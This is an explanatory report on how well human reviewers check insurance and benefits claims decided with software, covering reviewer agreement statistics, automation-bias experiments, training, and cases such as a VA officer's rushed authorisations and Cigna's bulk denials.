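Most US states license at least some kinds of adjuster, usually after an exam on insurance law and policy terms. The licence is therefore better evidence of that knowledge than of knowledge of construction or software. In health insurance, accreditation bodies such as URAC and NCQA examine the organisation that does the reviews, including whether licensed clinicians make the refusals on medical grounds. Neither a licence nor an accreditation measures how often a particular reviewer is right. An insurer could measure this by having senior staff re-decide a sample of claims without knowing who handled them first, then comparing the error rates of reviewers with and without a licence.

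VA does test individual staff on these trauma claims, but the test includes too few denials, which have a higher error rate than grants. A more experienced colleague checks each decision by a new claims processor until the processor has been at least 90% accurate on ten or more consecutive claims. Only 18% of the 726 decisions checked in early 2024 were denials. At that share, a processor who got every grant right and half the denials wrong would be right on 91% of claims and would pass a ten-claim test about 77% of the time. About one ten-claim test in seven would include no denials. VA has agreed to focus the checks more on denials.

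### Measuring whether reviewers agree

The inspectors also re-examined 74 denials that the experienced colleague had endorsed and found errors in 25. The colleague had seen the first decision, so the colleague's agreement with it was not independent. Measuring agreement properly requires two reviewers to decide the same files separately.

Two of the InsClaimBench experts judged the same 5,416 true-or-false items. Both answered "true" on 3,086 and "false" on 1,872, so they agreed on 4,958, or 91.5%. They would have agreed on some of these by chance. One expert answered "true" 59.3% of the time and the other 63.1%. Two people answering at random at those rates would both say "true" on 37.4% of the items (0.593 × 0.631) and "false" on 15.0% (0.407 × 0.369), so they would agree on 52.4%.

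Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond luck, as a share of the most that was possible beyond luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

κ = (0.915 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.82

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The other two experts, who worked on different files, had a kappa of 0.805.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all claims have the same answer. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of claims at random will agree 90.5% of the time, almost as often as the experts did, but their kappa will be zero.

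Even a high kappa does not mean the answers are right. On average, each expert matched the reference answers on 94.0% of the judgements, and the two in a pair disagreed on about 8.6%. Because each judgement has only two possible answers, both experts must have given the same wrong answer about 1.7% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, that would happen about 0.4% of the time. Either the experts share some misconceptions or some of the reference answers are wrong. Colleagues who work from the same manual probably share more misconceptions. For example, the VA raters who relied on a single blood pressure reading, as an email had told them they could, may well have agreed with one another.

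A trainer can use kappa to decide what to teach. She gives two reviewers the same 50 closed files, calculates kappa for each question, and has them talk through the questions with the lowest scores. If experienced reviewers also disagree on a question, the guidance is probably unclear, and more training won't help much until someone rewrites it. She should include some files whose right answers are well established, because two trainees can agree on a mistake.

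Training can reduce disagreement without removing it. Kunz and colleagues had four psychiatrists independently rate how much work each claimant could still do, from 0 to 100%. One interviewed the claimant and the other three watched a video of the interview. In the first study, of 30 claimants, the psychiatrists had limited training and did the ratings more than a year after it, on average. In the second, of 40 claimants, they had twice the hours of training and started rating about six weeks after it. The share of paired ratings within 25 points of each other rose from 61.6% to 73.6%. In a Swiss survey, three-quarters of the lawyers, judges and insurers wanted experts to differ by no more than 20 points, which is stricter than the 25 points used here.

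The studies were not randomised, and another measure, the intraclass correlation, hardly changed (0.43 and 0.44). This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between claimants, so more than half still came from the psychiatrists and from chance.

The psychiatrists may have lacked knowledge that their specialty does not teach. In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026), claimants with identical scores for functional limitations received ratings of remaining work capacity from 5 to 100%. The researchers mainly blame insufficient training, but also point out that psychiatrists are experts in mental health and not in what jobs demand. Agreement was closer when interviews covered more about the claimant's work.

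Disagreement on this scale limits what an agency can demand of software. If the agency tested software against one psychiatrist's rating of each claimant, software as good as a second trained psychiatrist would still be more than 25 points away about a quarter of the time. The agency might then reject it for errors that were partly the first psychiatrist's. A fairer test would compare the software with the average of several independent ratings, then measure how far each psychiatrist's ratings are from the average of the others'.

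### What staff know about AI, and what training changes

Researchers have looked less closely at whether claims staff understand the software they check. Mello and colleagues assessed AI tools at Stanford's health system and found that some of the staff who prepare insurance requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it is weak. They suspect the same of insurers' claims staff, but they are inferring this from hospital staff. They want insurers to teach their staff at least the tools' common errors and biases.

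In an analysis of reviews on the job site Glassdoor, 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, compared with 53% across all jobs (Carrier Management, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, interviewed Ahmad Jackson, whose former employer used AI to take first reports of losses. He said it sent many claims to the wrong department and included invented details in its summaries, some of which he unwittingly passed on to claimants and their attorneys.

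Workers also write more hostile reviews of AI when they expect layoffs, a Glassdoor economist told Taylor, so the 98% partly reflects fear for jobs. Distrusting a tool also doesn't make someone good at checking its output. An adjuster can be sure that a tool makes things up and still not know which sentence of a summary is invented until she opens the source. If she distrusts every output equally, she may also overturn correct ones.

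General courses on AI do not seem to be enough for reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

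Practice with a failing system may help more, but perhaps only against the kind of failure people have practised on. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing faults, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had experienced the misses were less likely to overlook later faults that the system failed to report, but just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. By analogy, a reviewer who once failed to notice that therapy notes were missing may look for the next missing page, yet still accept a recommendation that misreads the pages she has. Training should probably include practice files with both kinds of error.

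Subject knowledge gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The gap between experts and non-experts was smaller in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI had labelled incorrectly and lay people on 75.5%. Experts in both studies still often accepted bad advice, so an insurer can't rely on seniority alone.

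### Where the next experienced reviewers will come from

Adjusters usually become experts by deciding many ordinary claims, and software now handles a large share of those. Taylor reports that automation handles about 55% of all claims at the insurer Lemonade. New staff who get only the rest have less practice, and those claims can also mislead them. In the earlier example of approve-only automation, the insurer owed 90% of all claims but only 32% of the 1,400 that reached reviewers. A trainee who saw only those could come to expect that most claims are not owed, and would rarely see an ordinary burst-pipe claim to compare with the doubtful ones.

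Insurers are also hiring fewer beginners. According to Carrier Management, postings for entry-level adjusters have fallen 50% since 2025. Postings for all adjusters are down 55% from their post-pandemic peak, compared with 36% for the labour market as a whole. Postings for senior adjusters, however, remain about 80% above their 2017 level. According to government figures cited by Taylor, employment of adjusters fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026.

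AI is probably not the only cause. In Claims Journal's *AI May Be Tempering Insurer Hiring, New Analysis Shows* (2026), Jeff Rieder of the consultancy Aon suggested that some insurers had paused hiring to see what AI could do, but also mentioned productivity gains from other recent technology. Beginners can also lose practice for reasons unrelated to AI. Claims Journal (2025) quotes an experienced adjuster who says novices leave for independent firms that pay more, and go straight to catastrophe work instead of the daily claims they could learn on.

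Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* warns that insurers could end up with too few experienced adjusters for complex losses and catastrophes. The hiring figures make that plausible but can't confirm it yet, because anyone hired as a beginner in 2026 would take years to become a senior adjuster. The claims officers Deloitte interviewed put annual attrition at about 20% and said they lose nearly six years of experience with each departure. Insurers that relied more heavily on underprepared staff reported payouts up to 20% higher. These are insurers' own estimates, and higher payouts are not necessarily wrong, because experienced adjusters might also be better at refusing money the insurer owes.

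The proposed remedies have had little testing. Gina Reyes, who runs claims at the insurer Openly, recommends setting aside time for round tables at which adjusters work through difficult claims together. Deloitte describes insurers that train adjusters with video simulations of accidents and role-play with an AI. It mentions early signs of better engagement and retention of skills, but gives no figures on whether the trainees later decided claims more accurately. Deloitte puts the cost of onboarding a new adjuster at $8,000 to $10,000 in the first year, most of it spent on insurance basics, compliance and systems.

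Joel Raedeke of the claims firm Crawford told the trade publication CLM that he worries too much automation will turn adjusters into "button pushers". If a model drafts the plan for a claim, he says, the plan no longer belongs to the adjuster. Crawford often sends a model's findings first to a supervisor, who decides which are credible and passes those on to the adjuster in conversation. This protects adjusters from bad output, but the supervisor, rather than the adjuster, gets the practice in judging it.

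Practice claims would be cheap to try. A trainee could decide closed files before seeing the software's answer or the final result, with simple claims mixed in so that she learns what a normal one looks like. She could also practice on live claims from random audits, which include easy ones. A senior reviewer would have to decide each audited claim separately, because a trainee's answers are too unreliable to judge the software by. If the trainee also decided all 200 claims in the monthly audit described earlier, at $40 each, the extra cost would be $8,000 a month. This would give her regular practice on ordinary claims and let the insurer calculate a monthly kappa for her agreement with the senior reviewer.

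## How a machine's recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

A wrong recommendation can mislead even a reviewer who knows her subject, and she doesn't benefit from a correct one if she rejects it. Researchers have measured both effects in controlled experiments, most of which randomly assign people to different kinds of machine advice and compare their answers with the correct ones. Very few of these experiments involve people who work on claims, including one with caseworkers who advise applicants for food benefits and another with insurance physicians at a Dutch benefits agency. There seems to be no published experiment with insurance adjusters, so much of the evidence comes from radiologists, recruiters and members of the public.

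### Caseworkers and insurance physicians

For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the US food benefit programme, but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules without looking anything up. The questions covered points on which state agencies often make mistakes, such as which medical expenses an applicant may deduct. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

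The caseworkers got 49% of the questions right alone and 70% with chatbot suggestions. Their accuracy was 57% with the weakest chatbots, which were 53 to 73% accurate, and 76% with the strongest, which were 96 to 100% accurate. The typical question took about as long with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds).

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On 35 questions that at least some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right without a suggestion, 73% with a right one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on the questions caseworkers would usually have got right by themselves.

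| Questions | Alone | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot helps if right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% of the time |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the others. If a chatbot is right on a share *a* of the easy questions, caseworkers who use it will answer 85.4*a* + 29.7(1 − *a*) per cent of those questions correctly, which exceeds 75% only when *a* is above 0.81. That threshold is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The calculation assumes that people follow a bad chatbot as readily as a good one, which these caseworkers more or less did. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions whatever the quality, and their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy.

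For an insurer, this means recommendations help most on claims that its staff find hard. Where adjusters already decide a type of claim well, moderately accurate software could make their decisions worse.

The insurance physicians were much less likely to change their judgement. In *Use of a Decision Support Tool on Prognosis of Work Ability* (Louwerse, Huysmans and colleagues, 2020), 29 of them each read descriptions of six people on disability benefit. They predicted whether each person's ability to work would improve, stay the same or get worse within a year, then saw the prediction of a statistical model built from the records of 944 earlier claimants. They had disagreed with the model in 92 of 174 cases and changed their prognosis in only 20 of those, but their confidence in the cases where they disagreed fell from 7.0 to 6.0 on a ten-point scale.

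For a 58-year-old man who had had a brain haemorrhage, the model predicted deterioration, but only one of the 29 physicians initially did. After seeing the model's answer, three did. It is unclear whether the other 26 dismissed a useful warning or the model was wrong about him, because the study measured agreement with the model and not what later happened to the claimants.

### Anchoring on the advice

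Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their study, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. Half saw an AI's assessment before giving their own judgement and half saw it afterwards, which was the only difference between the groups. The AI was fictitious, and in the last case its assessment contradicted the witnesses.

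In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who had not yet seen its assessment judged the defendant correctly, against 37% of those who had. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who saw its assessment first got both right, against 35% of the others.

The effect persisted when the evidence was clearer. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, each with five witness statements that strongly pointed one way. Where the statements suggested innocence but the AI rated guilt as likely, people who had already seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not. An adjuster who reads the system's recommendation, "gradual leak, refuse", before she opens the plumber's invoice may likewise lean further towards refusal than the invoice justifies.

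Advice also seems to influence people more when it fits what they already believe. Green and Chen, whose work Agudo and colleagues summarise, varied the race of defendants in an experiment on predicting reoffending. People followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In claims work, a fraud score might have more effect on an adjuster who already distrusts the claimant's neighbourhood or accent.

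### Less effort as the software improves

Checking takes effort, and reviewers have less reason to do it when the software is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He gave them a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check the recruiters' choices against real scores. Recruiters with the good AI spent less time on each résumé, accepted its choice more often and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

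He explains this with a simple model in which a person checks the machine's advice only if the chance that it is wrong is high enough to justify the effort. Suppose a check is worth making when that chance is above 10%. If a weak AI is wrong 20% of the time, the person checks its advice and, in the model, always finds the right answer. If a better AI is wrong 5% of the time, she accepts its advice without checking, so 5% of her decisions are wrong.

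The result depends heavily on the assumption that a check always succeeds. If checking catches only 60% of errors and does no harm otherwise, the weak AI leaves 8% of decisions wrong and the better one still leaves 5%. Dell'Acqua notes that imperfect checking would change the shape of the relationship, but he expects the tension between quality and effort to remain.

Later experiments give stronger evidence for the drop in effort than for the drop in accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Showing them the AI's assessment still raised their accuracy, and the researchers estimate that the lost effort did little harm. The Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy levelled off, but did not fall, as the chatbot improved. They had not been told how accurate it was, whereas Dell'Acqua's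 recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, which may partly explain the different results.

### Errors too rare to expect

An adjuster who has just seen 100 correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. She can therefore easily miss a rare error that she would have recognised if she had looked.

In their mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this expectation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Among moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Ten images were enough to create the expectation, while an adjuster may work with reliable software for months.

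These experiments also contain far more errors than a working system should. The advice was wrong on 30% of Dratsch's later images and on a third of the criminal cases. An adjuster whose claims software is wrong 5% of the time will probably be less watchful than volunteers who met an error every few minutes. None of these trials tested error rates that low on their own, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

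Checking every decision can be difficult when time is short. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people from psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded students' work. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of errors the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The study did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

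Some errors, such as discrimination, may not show in any single case. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made mock hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory system about as often as one designed to be fair.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much. On the hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, when copying its answers would have given them 100%. The fact-checkers showed the same tendency. Those who saw the AI's assessment and made the decision themselves were right on 72.3% of statements, while the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%.

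Distrust of machines is one possible cause. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several studies in which people penalised an algorithm more than a person for mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, however, overconfidence explained nearly all of the problem. People gave about the right weight to the AI's assessment and too much to their own. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

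Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

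In one study, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. An adjuster could make the second mistake with photographs. Suppose she starts with no view about whether a leak was sudden, looks at the photographs and puts the chance at 70%. The software, using the same photographs, also gives 70%. If the two estimates rested on separate evidence, she could multiply the odds, 7 to 3 each, to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. But they rest on the same evidence, so the chance may still be close to 70%.

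Because of these errors, the radiology researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. When people alone did better than the AI alone, combining the two tended to help.

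Comparing the reviewer and software together with the better of the two alone is a strict test. Caseworkers using a chatbot that was 80 to 93% accurate reached 73% accuracy, below the chatbot but well above the 49% they managed alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, as it does in many states for medical refusals, the fairer question is whether the reviewer does better with the software than without it.

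### Seeing errors better, or only objecting more

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a reviewer's skill from her readiness to object. It needs her hit rate (the share of wrong decisions she catches) and her false-alarm rate (the share of right decisions she wrongly changes). These are the *r* and *q* in the rule for deciding which claims are worth a review.

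In a simple model, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each claim and objects when it passes a cutoff. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the levels overlap. If she lowers the cutoff, she catches more errors but also objects to more correct recommendations. She can catch more errors without objecting to more correct recommendations if she gets better at telling right from wrong ones.

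The usual measure of this ability is d′ (read "d prime"), the distance between the average suspicion in the two groups, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′, the difference between them, is 2.58.

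If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, this reviewer on average corrects 30 of them and wrongly changes 9.5 of the 950 correct decisions, leaving 29.5 claims wrong. Her manager then tells her to challenge the software more, and she lowers her cutoff for overriding it until she catches 80% of errors. Her d′ is still 2.58, so her false-alarm rate rises to 4.1%.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Claims wrong after review |
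|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| Objects more often | 80% | 4.1% | 2.58 | 40 | 39 | 49 |
| Sees errors better | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 40 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

If the reviewer objects more often, 49 claims end up wrong, almost as many as if nobody had reviewed them. A manager who counted only corrected errors would see the count rise from 30 to 40 and might reward her. Better training, or a search tool that takes her to the missing page, could instead raise her d′, which measures how well she tells wrong decisions from right ones.

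The right cutoff depends on the mix of claims. In the earlier example of approve-only automation, 1,400 proposed refusals reached reviewers and 450 were wrong. The reviewer who objects more often leaves about 129 claims wrong, compared with 190 for the same reviewer at the start. This calculation counts every error equally. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment, she should object to refusals even more readily.

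Researchers on AI advice use related measures under other names, such as *over-reliance*. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person gives the same answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only people who started with a different answer and then switched to the AI's. A reviewer who made the same mistake as the software before seeing its answer would be over-reliant under the first definition but not the second. Insurers that compare published figures should check which definition each uses.

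### What the remedies do to accuracy and time

**Own judgement first.** Asking for the reviewer's answer before she sees the software's is the remedy with the most evidence. In another experiment by Green and Chen, people estimated the probability that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate before seeing a risk score, and could revise it afterwards, were more accurate than people who saw the score first or never saw it. Buçinca and colleagues found something similar when people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less, though many still did.

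The protection from judging first can fade once the person sees the advice. In the first criminal-case experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right about the case in which the AI was wrong. After they saw its assessment, only 32 were right. Of the 42 who were then wrong, ten had adopted the AI's answer and 32 had chosen "medium", a compromise that the evidence did not support. Their final accuracy of 43% was not significantly higher than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. An adjuster might similarly compromise by offering half of what she had calculated, so an insurer should keep her first answer on record and ask for a reason when she changes it.

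Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also takes time, because they must read the claim closely enough to reach an answer, and it can make them hold on to their mistakes. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which few people changed their predictions of reoffending after seeing a computer's estimate. The Dutch physicians, who also answered first, were similarly reluctant to change their answers.

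**Hiding the advice.** The fact-checking experiment gives the clearest figures on accuracy and time together. In its second stage, 2,000 people each assessed 40 statements under five arrangements. Times are averaged over all statements, and those the AI settled alone count as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
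| Person decides, sees the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides, sees one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; person decides the rest and sees its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; person decides the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Hiding the AI's assessment lowered accuracy by 3.4 points when people decided every statement. It made almost no difference when the AI had already decided the statements on which it was confident, because its assessments of the rest were of little use. Radiologists did worse with uncertain predictions than with none. An insurer that sends only uncertain claims to people could therefore give adjusters the documents without the recommendation, at little risk to accuracy. If it also sends them claims for other reasons, such as a large sum, a confident recommendation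 on those claims may be worth showing.

**Showing confidence.** A precise probability did no better than the three rounded ones in accuracy or time, so a simple red, yellow or green label may be enough. But showing confidence does not ensure that reviewers use it well. The radiologists also saw probabilities, and the uncertain ones still made their diagnoses worse. The scores also need to be calibrated, as the fact-checkers' were.

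Explaining a machine's recommendation may help reviewers less than one might expect. *From Text to Trust* reports an experiment in which people predicted strangers' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with an AI's advice and, in some conditions, analysis written by a language model. Accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly among the three conditions. One possible reason is that a persuasive explanation is as easy to write for a wrong answer as for a right one. Gosciak and colleagues suggest instead quoting the policy rules exactly, so that a caseworker could look them up, and are testing whether this improves accuracy.

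Little evidence supports warning reviewers that the software may be wrong. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings had limited effect, and they caution that a warning could also lower trust in accurate suggestions. In signal-detection terms, a general warning lowers the cutoff and leaves d′ unchanged. Some raters apparently relied on VA's blood pressure sheets despite the notice on them. Attention is also limited, since 37% of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they had read an instruction carefully. A prompt tied to a particular fact ("the invoice mentions a split line; does the summary?") might raise d′ by directing the reviewer to the evidence, but these experiments did not test one.

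### How far the results carry over to claims

Wrong recommendations probably make adjusters less accurate, as they did lay people, caseworkers and radiologists. Nothing about an adjuster's training suggests that she would avoid this. The size of the effect is much less certain. The caseworkers could not look anything up, and the people judging criminal cases had only a few statements to go on. An adjuster who can telephone the plumber has a better chance of recovering from a bad recommendation. Radiologists did better when they had the clinical history, which suggests that extra information of this kind is worth collecting.

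Other differences would tend to make the effect worse in claims work. Volunteers in an experiment have no backlog, and nobody disciplines them for disagreeing with the software. The EDPS observes that staff may avoid overriding a system's output because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Claims software can also write a fluent justification for its answer, whereas the simulated AI in several of these experiments gave only a category or a rating. The right answer to a claim may also be in dispute, so an adjuster may never learn that the software misled her.

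An insurer could measure the effect on its own staff by giving reviewers closed claims with established answers, choosing at random who sees the recommendation and when, and comparing hit rates and false-alarm rates. It would need about 80 wrong recommendations in each group to distinguish a hit rate of 60% from one of 80% with reasonable reliability. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, that means about 1,600 claims per group. Planting extra errors would reduce that number, but if every third claim contains an error, reviewers will soon start looking for them, and the test would then overstate how many they catch in ordinary work.

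## Managing reviewers' time, pay and accuracy

Claims managers decide how many claims a reviewer must finish in a day, what counts towards a bonus and how many finished decisions a colleague checks. These choices can make a review worthless even when the reviewer is qualified and has full authority to object. At a VA office in Philadelphia, one officer approved tens of thousands of claims while hardly opening any document other than the decision itself.

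### One officer and 85,311 claims

After a rater decides a veteran's disability claim, another employee prepares the payment and the letter, and a senior officer authorises both. The senior officer does not reassess the disability, and VA says these officers are not trained to do so. They confirm that the right person signed the application, that the decision covers every condition claimed, and that the dates and service records are correct, which usually means opening several documents. VA regards them as the final safeguard against errors.

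The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) followed a tip that a manager was letting one senior officer approve hundreds of decisions a day "blindly". Over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the officer authorised 85,311 claims, about 19 times the average for the job. Each took an average of 4.7 minutes, against 21.1 minutes for other senior officers nationwide. The officer was about 4.5 times as fast, so must also have spent roughly four times as many hours on authorising as the average colleague.

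In the first half of 2024, the officer authorised about 15,600 decisions and opened about 17,700 documents. Roughly 91% of the documents were the rater's written explanation of the decision. Only 28 were claim applications, six were military separation papers and four were forms appointing a representative. For about 300 decisions, the officer opened no documents. The officer had little to check the decisions against, because a rater's explanation would not mention a condition that the rater overlooked.

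The inspectors re-examined a random sample of 32 of these decisions and found at least one error in 27, or 84%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from 73 to 95%. Over half of the decisions had procedural faults, such as a wrong label in VA's system, that did not directly affect anyone's benefits. Four led to wrong payments. In one, a private attorney with no authority to act for the veteran had signed the application, and VA overpaid about $14,300. In another case, nobody had decided the veteran's claim for sleep apnoea, though this had not led to a wrong payment.

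The inspectors put improper payments over the six months, including both underpayments and overpayments, at $2.2 million or more, with a central estimate of $11.8 million. Both figures extrapolate from the same four cases. The inspectors took no sample from other authorisers, so the 84% does not show how much of the error came from haste. Still, anyone who opened the application would have had a good chance of noticing the missing sleep apnoea.

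Local managers had a reason to leave the officer alone, because VA assessed them on the number of claims their office completed and sometimes based bonuses on it. In 2023 the officer's work came to 56% of the office's basic target. In 2024 the office completed 67,151 claims, just above the roughly 66,900 needed for the top rating. Without the officer's 22,530, it would have missed even the basic target of about 62,000, unless colleagues had taken over the work.

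In October 2023 a district director wrote that it was "not physically possible" to authorise so many claims and do the job properly. The office's director replied that the officer handled mostly simple claims, which a supervisor had already screened. But only about 55% of the officer's authorisations in early 2024 involved three or fewer conditions, and the supervisor told the inspectors that not every claim had been screened. Other authorisers checked the screened claims again because they would have to answer for any mistake.

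Two reviews by higher management, in August and December 2024, confirmed that the officer's output was extraordinary but made no recommendations. The second was meant to find practices that other offices could copy. Neither review examined which documents the officer had opened. VA accepted the inspectors' recommendations in 2025 and set a deadline of January 2026 for deciding whether it needed stronger controls.

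This officer approved decisions made by people, so the case can't show how often reviewers miss software's errors. But a reviewer of software recommendations may likewise receive finished decisions, be able to approve them with a click, and help her office meet its target with each approval. Automation bias may further incline her to agree. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of claims, whereas many raters make more varied mistakes.

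### What three checks a month can find

VA's quality reviewers generally check three randomly chosen decisions a month for each authoriser. The Philadelphia officer scored about 96.9% in 2023 and 2024, which met the standard. The VA Office of Inspector General attributes this score to the small sample, which covered less than 1% of the officer's work.

If 10% of a reviewer's decisions are wrong, the chance that three randomly chosen decisions are all right is 0.9³, or 73%. Over a year of 36 checks, the chance of finding no error falls to 0.9³⁶, or about 2%.

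| Share of decisions that are wrong | Three checks all clean | 36 checks all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 16% |
| 10% | 73% | 2% |
| 20% | 51% | 0.03% |
| 84% | 0.4% | Practically never |

The last row suggests that the small sample was not the main problem. If 84% of the officer's decisions contained an error that the quality reviewers would have counted, they would have found one nearly every month. The number of decisions checked matters much more than the percentage, since a random sample of 36 gives about as precise an estimate for 28,000 decisions as for 2,800. The inspectors looked at only 0.2% of the officer's decisions from those six months.

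VA's quality reviewers use a checklist, and six of its questions generally apply to authorisers. If the score is the share of questions passed, the officer would have scored about 86% even if every faulty decision had failed only one of the six. The quality reviewers must therefore have missed errors or counted them differently, much as VA's reviewers did when they gave the blood pressure sheets 100%. Three hundred checks of the same kind would probably have produced another good score.

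Larger samples are still useful for other reasons. Thirty-six checks will seldom distinguish a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time from one who is wrong 10% of the time, so ranking staff on them would be unfair. An officer who authorises 150 claims a day can also let through many errors before the next monthly check. This is the best argument for the sliding scale a senior VA official suggested, with more checks for people who handle more claims.

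### Cigna's bulk denials

The Philadelphia findings come from files that inspectors reopened, but no court has yet decided whether the best-known complaints about private insurers are true.

The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review claims. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, citing internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* gives these figures and the company's reply. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

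Patients sued Cigna in California and, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), accuse its doctors of denying thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the patients' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on employer plans.

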